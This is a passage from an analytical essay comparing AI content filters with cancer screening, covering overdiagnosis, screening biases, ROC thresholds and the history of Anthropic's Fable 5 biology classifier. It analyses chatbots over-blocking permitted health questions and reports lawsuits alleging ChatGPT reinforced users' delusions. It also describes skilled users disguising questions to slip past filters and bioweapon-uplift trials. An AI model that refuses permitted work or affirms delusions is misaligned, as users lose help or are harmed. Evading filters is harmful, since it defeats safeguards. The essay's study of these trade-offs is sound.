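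Harm to others can also begin with a user who isn't seeking help to hurt anyone. The same woman alleges that ChatGPT encouraged her former boyfriend's delusions. Fortune (2025) describes another case as the first lawsuit to link a chatbot to a homicide. If a chatbot reinforces someone's delusions, the remedy is to stop it from agreeing with those delusions, and there may be no single question that a filter should have blocked.

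These individual allegations can't establish how often such harm occurs. They are also little help in judging the risk of biological weapons, which developers cite to justify their strictest filters, since the worst case there is thousands of times larger than any harm alleged in these lawsuits.

### Why harmful answers are easier to see

A harmful answer usually leaves a transcript and sometimes an identifiable victim. Wan and ChatGPT exchanged more than 270,000 messages, according to 新周刊, and that record let reporters count her worries and her parents' lawyers quote the replies. If she had instead died because a filter blocked a question, the log would have contained a flagged message and perhaps nothing else, and her family might never have known that an answer could have helped.

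This can distort a comparison of the two harms. In a hypothetical year, answers injure 100 people and blocks injure 1,000. If one in ten injuries from answers becomes publicly known, but only one in 1,000 injuries from blocks, the public will hear of ten people injured by answers and one injured by a block. Blocking would then seem a tenth as harmful as answering, even though it injured ten times as many people.

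Many harmful answers also go unnoticed. Draelos and colleagues point out that after a medical catastrophe, hardly anyone is likely to search through the patient's chatbot history. In the bromide case, the doctors learned of ChatGPT's role but had no transcript. The known cases therefore understate the harm from both answers and blocks, probably by much more for blocks.

Courts are especially prone to this bias because they hear from people who can show an injury and a likely cause. Someone suing over a bad answer can at least produce the answer, whereas a patient suing over a block would have to prove what the missing answer would have said, that she would have followed it and that it would have helped. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports that Wan's parents argue ChatGPT was in effect practising medicine without a licence. EMARKETER's *New ChatGPT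 medical advice lawsuit tests limits of AI health disclaimers* predicts that lawyers will argue that telling someone to stay at home, or to change a medication, resembles a doctor's judgment. A developer could reduce that legal risk by refusing such questions, even if most of the people asking would be worse off.

The suit over the homicide asks the court to order OpenAI to install safeguards. Such an order could affect every user, but the court would hear mainly from the victim's estate and the company. Public officials face similar pressure. Florida was the first US state to sue OpenAI, alleging that the company released ChatGPT despite knowing of significant safety risks, according to Canadian Lawyer's *OpenAI faces suit after bipolar user’s brush with death*.

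Developers may also concentrate on the kinds of harm that have already become public. In May 2026, after the Raine lawsuit and others like it, OpenAI announced that ChatGPT could recognise risks that emerge gradually over a conversation. The announcement focused on suicide, self-harm and harm to others. 新周刊 notes that OpenAI didn't make clear whether the change covered someone gradually stopping a medication, the situation at the centre of the lawsuit Wan's parents filed five months later.

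None of this proves that developers block too much, because they also have commercial reasons to answer. Nelson's parents allege that OpenAI deliberately removed safety measures to keep users engaged. Blocks annoy paying customers, and developers can see that in complaints and cancelled subscriptions. But those customers are often programmers or researchers with work to finish, and developers are much less likely to notice a patient who gives up after one blocked question.

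Nobody can say exactly whose lives CT scans for lung cancer have saved, but the screening trial still measured how many deaths the scans prevented. A randomised trial of blocked questions, like the one suggested earlier, could measure the harm from blocking in the same way, along with any harm from answering.

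## Correct blocks that prevent no harm

A filter can correctly block a forbidden request and still prevent no harm if the answer would not have hurt anyone. Similarly, cancer screening finds some real cancers that would never have made the patient ill. Epidemiologists call this overdiagnosis.

### Overdiagnosis and false positives

An overdiagnosed woman has a tumour that pathologists correctly identify as cancer but that would never have troubled her, whereas a woman with a false-positive mammogram has no cancer. *Benefits and harms of mammography screening* (Løberg, Lousdal and colleagues, 2015) gives three reasons such a tumour might cause no trouble: it never grows enough to cause symptoms, it shrinks by itself, or the woman dies of something else first.

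Doctors can't tell these tumours from dangerous ones, so they treat them all. An overdiagnosed woman may have surgery, radiotherapy and chemotherapy with no chance of benefit, and she will probably believe that screening saved her life. Since no test can identify the women affected, researchers compare the number of cancers in screened and unscreened populations. If screening only found cancers earlier, the unscreened group would eventually have as many diagnoses. A gap that persists for many years is a sign of overdiagnosis.

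### Estimates for breast screening

Published estimates of overdiagnosis in breast screening range from none to 54%, according to Løberg and colleagues. The lowest come from statistical models, which tend to assume that every tumour keeps growing and so leave out some overdiagnosis. Part of the range comes from the choice of denominator. In Norwegian data, the same overdiagnosed cancers amount to 19.4% of the cancers expected in women aged 50 to 99, but 45.5% of those expected at ages 50 to 69.

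The table gives four estimates as numbers of women per 1,000, which are easier to compare than percentages. *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening* summarises the most favourable estimate, from EUROSCREEN, a European research group. The UK Independent Panel reviewed the NHS programme in 2012 for Cancer Research UK and the Department of Health. *What do Cochrane systematic reviews say about the clinical effectiveness of screening* gives the figures from Cochrane, an organisation that reviews medical evidence. These figures cover ten years of screening, while the others cover about twenty.

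| Estimate | Breast cancer deaths prevented | Women overdiagnosed | Overdiagnosed for each death prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| EUROSCREEN (2012) | 7–9 | 4 | About 0.5 |
| UK Independent Panel (2012) | 4.3 | 12.9 | 3 |
| Cochrane (2013) | 0.5 | 5 | 10 |
| Løberg and colleagues (2015) | 2–3 | 15 | 5–7.5 |

The estimates differ partly because the reviewers trusted different trials. The UK panel accepted a 20% reduction in breast cancer deaths, whereas the Cochrane reviewers used 15% to allow for flaws in some of the trials. Cochrane also counted only the benefit observed in the trials and did not assume it would last for 20 years. Woolley (2013), in *Cherry-picking of evidence fails to accurately show extent of overdiagnosis*, objected that EUROSCREEN had extrapolated far beyond its data. But a later cohort study, reported in *Benefits and harms of breast cancer screening*, estimated 1.25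 overdiagnosed women for each death prevented, which is closer to EUROSCREEN's estimate than to Cochrane's.

The dispute is therefore about whether screening overdiagnoses more women than it saves. All four estimates imply that a programme can't count each cancer it finds as a life saved.

### Thyroid cancer in South Korea

South Korea launched a national cancer screening programme in 1999. It didn't cover thyroid cancer, but cheap ultrasound scans became widespread, and by 2011 doctors were diagnosing thyroid cancer at 15 times the 1993 rate, according to *Nationwide cohort study on the epidemiology and survival outcomes of thyroid cancer*. In 2014, some Korean doctors publicly called for an end to the overdiagnosis, as *Income differences in screening, incidence, postoperative complications, and mortality of thyroid cancer* describes. New diagnoses fell from 91.9 per 100,000 people in 2012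 to 50.6 in 2015.

Those figures come from *Thyroid cancer-specific mortality during 2005–2018 in Korea, aftermath of the overdiagnosis issue* (Kim, Choi and colleagues, 2024), a study of 434,228 patients. Surgeons removed the whole thyroid from two-thirds of the patients, and nine in ten received thyroid hormone for more than 90 days.

Thyroid cancer deaths in the population as a whole kept falling even after diagnoses dropped, which suggests that many of the earlier diagnoses had done no good. But Kim and colleagues found that the death rate among diagnosed patients rose from 0.76 per 1,000 patient-years for those diagnosed in 2013 to 2.70 for those diagnosed in 2018, and they worry that doctors may now be overlooking dangerous tumours.

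But the rate among patients would rise even if the number of deaths stayed the same, because doctors now diagnose fewer harmless tumours. The fall in diagnoses could raise the rate by a factor of about 1.8 at most, but it rose by a factor of 3.6. Short follow-up may explain some of the rest, since the researchers followed patients diagnosed in 2018 for two years at most, and the most aggressive cancers kill early. The figures are compatible with widespread overdiagnosis, but they don't rule out that doctors now find some dangerous cancers later than they used to.

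### Neuroblastoma in infants

The evidence on neuroblastoma, a childhood cancer that sometimes disappears without treatment, is stronger because two studies compared screened children with unscreened ones. Japan began testing babies' urine for signs of the disease in 1973, starting in Kyoto, and extended the programme nationwide in the 1980s. *Neuroblastoma Mass Screening* (Katanoda, 2016) reports that survival among patients in Kyoto rose from 17.1% to 72.2%.

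Researchers in Quebec then screened babies at three weeks and six months. Doctors diagnosed 118 cases instead of the expected 54.5, but the number of advanced cancers didn't fall. A German study that screened one-year-olds found 3.5 deaths per 100,000 births in the screened areas and 3.8 elsewhere, a difference that chance could easily explain. Woods (2021), in *Screening for Neuroblastoma Using Urinary Catecholamines*, explains that most of the tumours that screening found would have regressed or responded to mild treatment. The tumours it missed were much more likely to be aggressive.

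Extra diagnoses can greatly raise survival rates without saving anyone. Suppose 17 of 100 children diagnosed with a disease survive, and screening then adds 117 harmless cases, roughly the proportion seen in Quebec. All 117 survive, so the survival rate rises from 17% to 62%, but the same 83 children still die.

Japan halted its screening programme in 2003. A Japanese study had found 72% lower mortality among screened children, but only 10% of the children in it were unscreened, and they may have been at higher risk for other reasons. Katanoda also describes a later study in Osaka that found no rise in deaths after screening stopped.

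### When a correct block changes nothing

Overdiagnosis is possible because pathologists define cancer by how the cells look, and some cells that look like cancer do no damage. Developers similarly define forbidden requests mainly by their content, so a request can fit the definition even though blocking it prevents no harm. The person asking may mean no harm, lack the means to cause any, or be able to find the answer elsewhere.

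Suppose a doctor is treating a farmworker for pesticide poisoning and asks how the chemical affects the nerves and how much is fatal. Some pesticides act on the body in the same way as nerve agents, so the question could easily fall within a ban on toxicology. In August 2026, Anthropic said that Fable 5 still sent toxicology requests to a weaker model, Opus 5, but would give healthcare professionals more support with clinical tasks. Blocking the doctor's question is a false positive if Anthropic means to exempt such questions, and correct under its policy if it means to cover them. In either case the block prevents no harm, because the doctor is trying to save the patient.

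A developer that labels requests by its own policy would nevertheless count the second block as a success.

A textbook question can be harmless to answer even if the asker is dangerous. Suppose someone who wants to poison people asks how botulinum toxin paralyses muscles. Pharmacology textbooks explain this, so a block delays the person by only a few minutes.

That reasoning works for single facts but not always for a long series of them. Anthropic's *Why do we take LLMs seriously as a potential source of biorisk?* (2025) points out that the internet is cluttered with misleading information, and that a website can't help in real time when a difficult process goes wrong. Someone who asks 50 textbook questions might get a workable plan that no textbook contains. Blocking those questions could prevent harm even though none of the answers is secret.

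A lack of means to cause harm is harder to recognise. A person who asks how to grow a dangerous bacterium may have no laboratory and no idea how to use one, but the filter can't detect that. Doctors have the same problem when they find a tumour that might be harmless, because they can't tell whether it will cause harm.

Overdiagnosis usually harms a patient much more than a false positive does, because it leads to cancer treatment. For a user of a medical AI assistant, however, a correct block that prevents no harm is about as bad as a false positive, since the user loses the same answer either way. These blocks matter mainly because they make the filter look more beneficial than it is. If only one in ten correct blocks prevented harm, the 105 false alarms for each correct block in the earlier example would become about 1,050 for each block that prevented harm.

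### Lead-time bias and length bias

Earlier diagnosis can make patients appear to live longer even when they die at the same age, an effect epidemiologists call lead-time bias. Suppose 100 people will all die of a cancer at 70. Without screening, doctors diagnose them at 67, when symptoms appear, and five-year survival is 0%. If screening moves the diagnosis to 63, five-year survival rises to 100%, although all 100 people still die at 70.

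Reports of catching an attacker sooner can also be misleading. Suppose account monitoring would lead a developer to ban a user in the eighth week of probing, but a new filter leads to a ban in the first. The developer can truthfully report catching the user seven weeks earlier, but the earlier ban prevents harm only if the user would have learned something useful in those weeks.

Screening also finds slow-growing tumours more readily than fast ones, because slow ones are detectable for longer before they cause symptoms. Suppose 100 slow tumours and 100 fast ones appear in a city each year. The slow ones are detectable for four years before symptoms and the fast ones for three months, so one round of perfect screening would find 400 slow tumours and 25 fast ones. If 90% of people with slow tumours and 20% with fast ones survive for five years, average survival is 55% across all new tumours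 but 86% among those found by screening, even if early treatment does nothing. This is length bias, and the aggressive neuroblastomas that the Quebec programme missed are a real example.

Filters probably have a similar bias towards catching clumsy requests. A beginner may ask dozens of questions in plain terms, any of which could trigger the filter, while an expert may need only one or two answers and can disguise the questions better.

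Suppose a filter receives 900 clumsy requests and 100 skilled ones, and blocks 95% of the clumsy requests and 20% of the skilled ones. It blocks 87.5% of all the requests. If a clumsy request has a 1 in 10,000 chance of leading to an attack and a skilled one has a 1 in 100 chance, the filter prevents only 26% of the expected attacks.

The gap would be smaller if skilled people gained little from the assistant. A state weapons laboratory, for example, already employs experts and might manage without it. Anthropic argues that AI could still speed up state weapons programmes, citing a US intelligence assessment that several states probably have them.

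### Why screening trials count deaths

Lead time, length bias and overdiagnosis can all improve survival figures, but none can reduce deaths. Trials therefore randomly assign people to screening or no screening and compare deaths in the two groups. Researchers disagree about whether to count all deaths or only those from the cancer being screened for.

Bretthauer, Wieszczy and colleagues, in *Estimated Lifetime Gained With Cancer Screening Tests* (2023), counted all deaths, because screening can also kill people through complications of tests and treatment. They combined 18 trials with 2.1 million participants and estimated how much longer people lived if they were in the screening group:

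| Test | Days of life gained | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Sigmoidoscopy (examination of the lower bowel) | 110 | 0 to 274 |
| CT scan for lung cancer | 107 | −286 to 430 |
| Colonoscopy | 37 | −146 to 146 |
| PSA blood test for prostate cancer | 37 | −37 to 73 |
| Mammography | 0 | −190 to 237 |
| Test for blood in stool | 0 | −71 to 71 |

Bretthauer and colleagues concluded that the evidence doesn't support the claim that common screening tests extend life, except possibly for sigmoidoscopy. But the confidence intervals are too wide to show that the other tests are useless. The interval for mammography, for example, includes a gain of nearly eight months of life.

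Deaths from all causes are an insensitive measure of screening's benefit because any one cancer causes few of them. Lei, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Noncancer-Related Mortality in Randomized Clinical Trials*, calculated that a 20% cut in breast cancer deaths would reduce all deaths in the mammography trials by only about 1.6%. In their reanalysis of 17 of the trials, deaths from causes other than the targeted cancer were 0.2% higher in the screening groups, with a confidence interval from 0.5% lower to 0.9% higher. They argue that if screening prevents cancer deaths and barely affects other deaths, it must save lives.

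The argument is convincing for breast and lung screening, where the expected benefit is well above 0.9%. It is weaker for bowel screening, where a 20% cut in bowel cancer deaths would reduce all deaths by only about 0.7%. The largest increase compatible with the data could cancel out that reduction.

### A test that found more cancers

The NHS-Galleri trial shows that a test can perform well by the usual measures of accuracy and still miss its main goal. Galleri checks DNA circulating in the blood for traces of many cancers. About 142,000 volunteers in England joined the trial, and half had the test once a year for three years alongside ordinary screening.

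Gibbs (2026), in *First papers published from major NHS cancer blood test trial*, reports that fewer than 0.5% of people without cancer tested positive, and that about half of the positive results were correct. For lung scans, only 4% of positive results are correct. But the blood test detected only about a third of cancers.

Screening found 1,173 cancers in the Galleri group and 290 in the control group, a difference of 883, according to The ASCO Post's *Annual Galleri Screening Reduced Stage IV Cancer Diagnoses but Missed Primary Endpoint*. Total diagnoses differed by only 237 (3,637 versus 3,400), so doctors would have diagnosed most of the extra cancers during the trial anyway. The remaining 237 could be cancers that will appear later in the control group, or overdiagnosed ones, and only longer follow-up can distinguish the two. A company that counted detections could still claim all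 883 as successes.

The trial aimed to cut diagnoses of stage 3 and stage 4 cancer, the most advanced stages, by 20%. Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Grail multicancer early detection test did not significantly reduce Stage III*, explains that these diagnoses were instead 3% more common in the Galleri group, a difference that could be due to chance. Stage 4 diagnoses alone fell by 14%, which also wasn't statistically significant. One of the lead investigators, quoted in NHS-Galleri, emphasises a fall of more than 20% in stage 4 cancers on a secondary measure. A shift from stage 4 to stage 3 could help patients even if the combined total stayed the same. The editorial published with the results still gave an "unambiguous" no to using the test across the population.

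Late-stage diagnoses are themselves a substitute for deaths, which take much longer to count. In *Late-Stage Outcomes as Surrogates for Mortality in Cancer Screening Trials*, Rebolj, Brentnall and colleagues (2025) compared the two in 57 trials and found a correlation of 0.69 overall, with values from 0.58 for bowel cancer to 0.91 for lung cancer. The substitute is good enough to expose some failures. *Alternative endpoints to mortality in cancer screening trials* notes that screening for thyroid cancer and neuroblastoma would have failed a test based on this measure.

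The reduction in late-stage cancers is less reliable for estimating how many lives a test will save. In *Clinical Significance of a Multicancer Screening Trial With Stage-Based End Points*, Etzioni, Gogebakan and colleagues simulated a trial like NHS-Galleri under several assumptions. The reduction in late-stage cancers ranged from 6% to 23%, but the reduction in cancer deaths over five years ranged only from 6% to 9%.

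### Testing what a model adds

Developers can't judge a filter against biological weapons by counting deaths, because attacks are too rare. Suppose that without the filter, an attack would kill a million people once every 50 years on average. A filter that prevented these attacks would save an average of 20,000 lives a year, but a ten-year study without the filter would still have about an 82% chance of recording no attack.

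Developers test whether a model gives people abilities they couldn't get from other sources. In trials Anthropic described in 2025, participants had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some could use only the internet, while others also had a version of Claude without safeguards. Biodefence experts graded the plans. Participants with Claude Opus 4 scored much higher than the internet group and made far fewer critical errors. A similar experiment by other researchers in 2023, with older models, had found no significant difference, so these results can go out of date quickly.

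Someone with a good plan for a weapon is still far from being able to make one. In 2024, Anthropic ran a laboratory trial in which eight people carried out basic biology procedures with or without Claude. The trial found no sign that Claude helped. However, eight people are too few to settle the matter, and those with only the internet did surprisingly well, which left Claude less room to make a difference. Their success suggests that a lack of practical skill may protect the public less than many experts have assumed.

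Such tests help show whether an asker could find the same help elsewhere. If people with a model do no better than people with a search engine, blocking their questions will probably prevent little harm. But someone blocked by Fable 5's filter can also turn to the fallback model or another company's assistant. To estimate what the filter achieves, a developer would need to compare Fable 5 with the best of those alternatives as well as with the internet.

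The tests don't measure how many people want to carry out an attack, whether they could obtain the materials, whether they would persist after a failure, or whether a filter would recognise a skilled attacker's questions. There are also too few attacks to check how well the scores predict them, whereas Rebolj and colleagues could make this kind of check against late-stage cancers and deaths. A high score is a good reason to take precautions with a model, but it can't be used to calculate how many lives a filter saves.

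Developers should still measure more common harms even though catastrophes are rare. Overdoses, accidental poisonings and suicides happen often enough to measure, so a developer that blocks questions to prevent them could check whether injuries or deaths fall.

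## Choosing how readily the system blocks

A developer can usually make a filter block more or fewer questions by moving its threshold. The best setting depends on how much harm a wrongful block does, how much harm a correct block prevents, and how common harmful requests are. Doctors face the same problem when they decide how likely a disease must be before they treat it, and they have had a formula for it since the 1970s.

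### A threshold for one question

Let c be the cost of blocking a harmless question and L the loss averted by blocking a harmful one. Suppose that a question has a probability q of being harmful, given everything the filter can tell from the text. Letting it through carries an expected loss of q × L, and blocking it carries an expected cost of (1 − q) × c. Blocking is the better choice when q × L is larger than (1 − q) × c, which rearranges to:

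block if q > c ÷ (c + L)

The physicians Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer derived the same threshold for medical treatment in 1975. In their version, c is the harm of treating someone who doesn't have the disease and L is the benefit of treating someone who does.

If a correct block averts 1,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes, blocking is justified whenever the chance that a question is harmful exceeds 1 in 1,001. Blocking a question that is 99.8% likely to be harmless is then the right decision, even though nearly all such blocks will be wrongful.

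By default, the open safety classifier described at the start flags text that scores above 0.5. If its scores were true probabilities, that threshold would be right only if missing a harmful request did as much damage as blocking a harmless one (L = c). Classifier scores are rarely true probabilities, especially if the training data contained far more harmful text than real traffic does, so an operator has to choose the threshold by checking the filter's error rates.

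### The best point on the ROC curve

An ROC curve plots a filter's sensitivity against its false-positive rate at every threshold. The setting a developer chooses is the operating point. Lowering the threshold makes the filter catch more harmful requests but also block more harmless questions, which moves the operating point up and to the right. The curve usually starts steep because high thresholds block only the most suspicious requests, and it flattens as lower thresholds also block questions that look ordinary.

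Let p be the base rate. A small move along the curve raises sensitivity by Δs and the false-positive rate by Δf. Per question, the move averts p × L × Δs of harm and costs (1 − p) × c × Δf. It is worth making as long as the harm averted is greater than the cost, so the best operating point is where the slope of the curve, Δs ÷ Δf, has fallen to:

best slope = ((1 − p) ÷ p) × (c ÷ L)

With a base rate of 1 in 10,000, the formulas give these results:

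| L ÷ c | Block if the probability of harm exceeds | Best slope |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in 1,001 | About 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 in 10,001 | About 1 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 100,001 | About 0.1 |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,001 | About 0.01 |

At a slope of 10, the developer chooses a point on the steep part of the curve and blocks few questions, while at 0.01 the point is far along the flat part and the filter blocks a great many. The slope also sets the threshold for a single question, which the filter should block only if its wording multiplies the odds of harm by at least that number. At 10, the wording must raise the odds at least tenfold, but at 0.01 the filter should block even a question whose wording makes harm 50 times less likely than average.

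Since almost all questions are harmless, 1 − p is close to one and the best slope is roughly c ÷ (p × L). A developer therefore doesn't need to know the base rate p and the loss L separately, only their product, which is the expected harm per question. But L must include only the loss that a block averts. If nine in ten correct blocks prevent no harm, L is a tenth as large and the best slope is ten times as steep.

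### What the last few catches cost

In an invented example, 100 out of a million questions are harmful, and a filter catches 95% of them while also blocking 1% of the harmless questions. Its developer could raise the share of harmful questions caught to 99%, but the filter would then block 48.6% of the harmless ones. That is the same as the share of health questions that Fable 5's filter rerouted in the June audit.

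The wide setting catches four more harmful requests than the narrow one but wrongly blocks 475,952 more harmless questions, or about 119,000 for each additional harmful request caught. The wide setting's overall average is much lower, at about 4,900 wrongly blocked questions per harmful request caught, because it includes the 95 requests that the narrow setting would have caught anyway.

The last test in a screening series can cost far more per case found than the series does on average. Duncan Neuhauser and Ann Lewicki made this point in 1975 in *What Do We Gain from the Sixth Stool Guaiac?*, which examined a proposal to run six successive tests for hidden blood in the stool, a possible sign of bowel cancer. They calculated that the six tests together cost $2,451 for each cancer found, but that the sixth test alone cost $47 million for each additional cancer it found. Economists later disputed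 the $47 million figure, but the point doesn't depend on the exact amount.

The wide setting is justified only if each additional catch prevents at least 119,000 times as much harm as a wrongful block causes. If a wrongful block delays a user by one minute, 119,000 of them add up to about 83 days of delay.

### Two ways to score a filter

Researchers often summarise a test with an index that the statistician W. J. Youden proposed in 1950:

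Youden's index = sensitivity + specificity − 1

The narrow setting scores 0.94 and the wide one 0.504, so the narrow setting ranks higher however severe the harm is. The formula doesn't include c or L, but choosing the highest score still assumes a ratio between them. The index peaks where the slope of the ROC curve is 1, which is the best point only if L ÷ c equals (1 − p) ÷ p. That ratio is 9,999 at a base rate of 1 in 10,000 and 99 at a base rate of 1 in 100, so a developer who relies on the index is assuming that a harm 100 times rarer is about 100 times worse.

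Andrew Vickers and Elena Elkin (2006), in *Decision Curve Analysis*, proposed a score that makes the assumption explicit:

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × (t ÷ (1 − t))

Here n is the number of people tested and t is the probability of disease above which a doctor would treat. For a filter, t is the blocking threshold c ÷ (c + L), so t ÷ (1 − t) is simply c ÷ L. The formula counts the harmful requests blocked and subtracts the wrongful blocks after converting them to the same unit. Vickers and Elkin compare each test with treating everyone and treating no one. The table does the same for the invented filter, and gives the net benefit per million questions:

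| Policy | L ÷ c = 1,000 | L ÷ c = 200,000 | L ÷ c = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Block nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Narrow setting (1% false positives) | 85.0 | 95.0 | 95.0 |
| Wide setting (48.6% false positives) | −387.0 | 96.6 | 98.5 |
| Block everything | −899.9 | 95.0 | 99.0 |

The narrow setting is the best of the four policies when L ÷ c is between about 105 and 119,000. The wide setting is best between about 119,000 and 514,000. Above that, the developer should send every health question to the weaker model.

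Vickers and Elkin recommend plotting net benefit over a range of thresholds, so that people who disagree about the harms can each find the policy that suits their view. This would be useful for blocking, because estimates of L vary widely.

### How Fable 5's biology filter changed

Anthropic's earlier models blocked only a narrow set of questions related to biological weapons. With Fable 5, the company was no longer sure this was enough, because it was worried about well-resourced attackers and models had become better at real scientific work. In one test, Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 with fewer safeguards, predicted how genetic changes would affect the assembly of a virus's outer shell. Gene therapies use this kind of virus to deliver treatment. Mythos-class models beat specialised protein models at the task, although Anthropic hadn't trained them for it.

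When Fable 5 launched on 9 June 2026, its safeguards sent most questions about biology and chemistry to Opus 4.8. Anthropic acknowledged that the safeguards were too broad and said it had prioritized early release over precision.

Three days later, US export controls led Anthropic to suspend the model for all users. On 30 June, the day before Fable 5 returned, Anthropic explained the safety margin in the model's cybersecurity filter. It had made the margin much larger than at any previous launch. A wide margin catches more harmful requests. It also limits the damage when someone gets past the filter, because many successful attacks get only slightly past the boundary, where most of what the filter blocks is harmless.

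The safeguard changes that Anthropic announced with the return concerned cybersecurity. But within days, some users complained that the model was blocking basic biology questions, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. Constantin (2026) writes in *'Access versus catastrophe'* that the blocking became a running joke and that some users' sessions stopped mid-task.

In August, Anthropic announced a new biology classifier that applied the idea of a safety margin. The company had rewritten the classifier's "constitution", the written rules that separate allowed from restricted content, to spell out which harmless uses were exempt. It asked experts inside and outside the company to comment on the changes, then built new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. The update cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85%. Users asking about symptoms, lab results or school biology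 were meant to notice the difference. Requests about dual-use research still led to a fallback, by then to Opus 5.

The 85% reported in August was the fall in all biology-related fallbacks, but Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, which introduced the next version in September, gives it as the fall in how often the filter fired on harmless requests about elementary biology and medicine. The August claim is stronger because the total includes researchers' questions that the new filter still blocks. If it is right, and if the new filter still catches everything harmful or dual-use that the old one caught, then at least 85% of the old filter's biology blocks in those tests were on questions that Anthropic is now willing to let Fable 5 answer. The September claim is enough to support the earlier estimate that the filter would now reroute about 7% of the audit's questions.

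The broad policy was still in place when Fable 5.2 launched on 9 November 2026. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that strong biology safeguards allow the company to offer the model to everyone. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many biology questions still go to a less capable model, Opus 5 in most of the company's apps. The page gives no false-positive rate for health questions.

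Anthropic's help pages list biology among the categories where its filters had the lowest false-positive rates as of September, but again give no number. That would be a remarkable change in three months, but Anthropic may not count blocks on honest dual-use research as false positives.

### A new setting or a better filter

A developer can cut false positives by raising the existing filter's threshold, but this moves the filter back along the same ROC curve and lets more harmful requests through. The developer can also build a filter that separates harmful from harmless questions more accurately. Such a filter has a higher ROC curve, so false positives can fall without any loss of sensitivity.

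In August, Anthropic seems to have both improved the classifier's discrimination and reduced its margin. Its diagram shows the boundary moving so that more harmless requests pass, and the company says the classifier now better distinguishes harmless questions from dual-use ones. The retraining makes a better curve likely, but the 85% figure alone isn't enough to determine how much each change contributed.

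Suppose the invented filter started at the wide setting, with a sensitivity of 99%, and its developer cut the false-positive rate by 85%, from 48.6% to 7.3%. If the new filter still caught 99% of harmful requests, it would clearly be better. If the developer had only raised the threshold, sensitivity might have fallen to about 95.5%, assuming a straight line between the two known points on the curve. Users with harmless questions would see the same improvement in both cases, so the drop in false positives isn't enough to tell whether the filter now misses more harmful requests.

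Anthropic could tell these cases apart fairly easily. On a test set of 500 harmful requests, a filter with 99% sensitivity would miss about five, and one with 95.5% would miss about 22. Real attackers might find gaps that the test set doesn't cover, but running both versions of the filter on it would at least show whether the update made the filter miss more harmful requests.

Anthropic did not give the sensitivity of either the new filter or the old one. It also did not give a false-positive rate for health questions, the share of traffic inside the safety margin, or an estimate of how many biology requests are harmful. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can calculate the filter's net benefit or tell whether the June setting was close to the best one.

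### Anthropic's case for a wide filter

Anthropic's defence of the June launch rests on four premises:

1. Misuse of Fable 5 in biology could cause a catastrophe.
2. Fable 5 could give an attacker help that isn't available elsewhere.
3. A wrongly blocked user loses little, because an Opus model answers instead.
4. The alternative to a very broad filter was to hold the model back for weeks or months.

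**Catastrophe.** For a catastrophe such as a biological attack, L is the size of the catastrophe multiplied by the chance that one harmful request leads to it. Nobody knows that chance, and the best setting depends on it. Suppose that a wrongful block wastes one minute and that each death takes away 40 years of life, or about 21 million minutes. If a harmful request had a one in a billion chance of leading to an attack that killed a million people, the expected loss would be a thousandth of a death, or 21,000 minutes, and the narrow setting would be best in the invented example. If the chance were one in ten million, the expected loss would be 2.1 million minutes, and blocking everything would be best.

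No evidence can show whether the chance of a catastrophe is one in a billion or one in ten million, so the possibility of one can't settle how wide the filter should be. It still makes caution reasonable while a developer learns more, because the developer can easily narrow a filter that proves too wide but can't undo an epidemic. That caution is easier to justify for specialist questions about viruses than for a question about blue lips, since consumer health advice would rarely help someone make a weapon.

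The premise of added capability rests on Anthropic's own assessments. The virus-shell test is relevant evidence, but it covers one step in designing gene therapies, and the company describes shell assembly as the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from a later exercise in which teams used Mythos 5.2 on scenarios including one about bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. Thirteen of the 16 participants in that scenario said they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without the model. Graders estimated that the teams' work would have taken 15 working days to reproduce without it, compared with 8.4 days for work done with Opus 5.5. But no report had ever scored more than 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model tended to overestimate how original its ideas were.

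The model evidently saves skilled people a lot of time. It's much less clear whether it would enable someone to produce a weapon. Anthropic decided that Mythos 5.2 hadn't crossed its second threshold for biological risk. Mowshowitz agrees, but doubts that this kind of exercise would give warning before a model does cross it.

Anthropic rightly argues that an answer from Opus is far better than a refusal. But not every user got an answer from Opus, because other developers' products refused flagged questions unless those developers had set up fallback. Opus models also have their own filters, which can block the question again.

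One false alarm can also affect later questions. Anthropic says that after a switch, the conversation stays on Opus unless the user changes it back. Even then, the original question remains in the conversation and can set off the filter again. A patient whose first message names her cancer may therefore get the weaker model for everything she asks afterwards, including how to arrange time off work. Anthropic also charges for some blocked requests, including biology questions stopped before any output, to discourage organised attacks on its filters.

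These losses can change which setting is best. With a one in ten million chance of catastrophe, a loss of one minute per false alarm gave a ratio of 2.1 million, which favoured blocking everything. If each false alarm took an hour, the ratio would be 35,000 and the narrow setting would be best.

The claim that Fable 5 is uniquely dangerous is also in tension with the claim that users lose little when the system falls back to Opus. Sending an attacker to Opus would prevent little harm if Opus were nearly as good at everything, and honest users would lose a lot if it were much worse at everything. Anthropic's approach works only if Opus is much worse at designing viruses but about as good at explaining a lab report. This is plausible, because explaining a lab report is far easier, but it is untested.

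The gap between the main model and its fallback may also be growing. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult academic questions, Anthropic reports that Fable 5 scored 63.8% with tools and Opus 5 scored 63.6%. It reports 74.2% for Fable 5.2, but that model's biology questions still fall back to Opus 5. The newer Opus 5.5 may be too capable in biology to serve as a fallback, since it scored 82.6% on a protein-design test without safeguards, close to the 85.1% of Mythos 5.2. If so, users whose health questions are blocked will get answers from a model that falls further behind as the main model improves.

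If Anthropic had held Fable 5 back, people with health questions would have used Opus 4.8 anyway. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an analysis of the launch on the forum LessWrong, argues that for users in general, the realistic alternative to getting Opus 5% of the time was getting it 100% of the time. Compared with a delay, most wrongful blocks in Anthropic's own apps left users almost no worse off, while programmers and others gained a better model.

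The argument is persuasive for a short period if those were the only two options, but Anthropic might have had others. It had already described a two-stage filter that flagged only 0.05% of queries in a trial on another model, although that filter targeted weapons rather than biology as a whole. It could also have opened access for vetted researchers on launch day. Outsiders can't tell whether either option would have been ready or safe enough in June.

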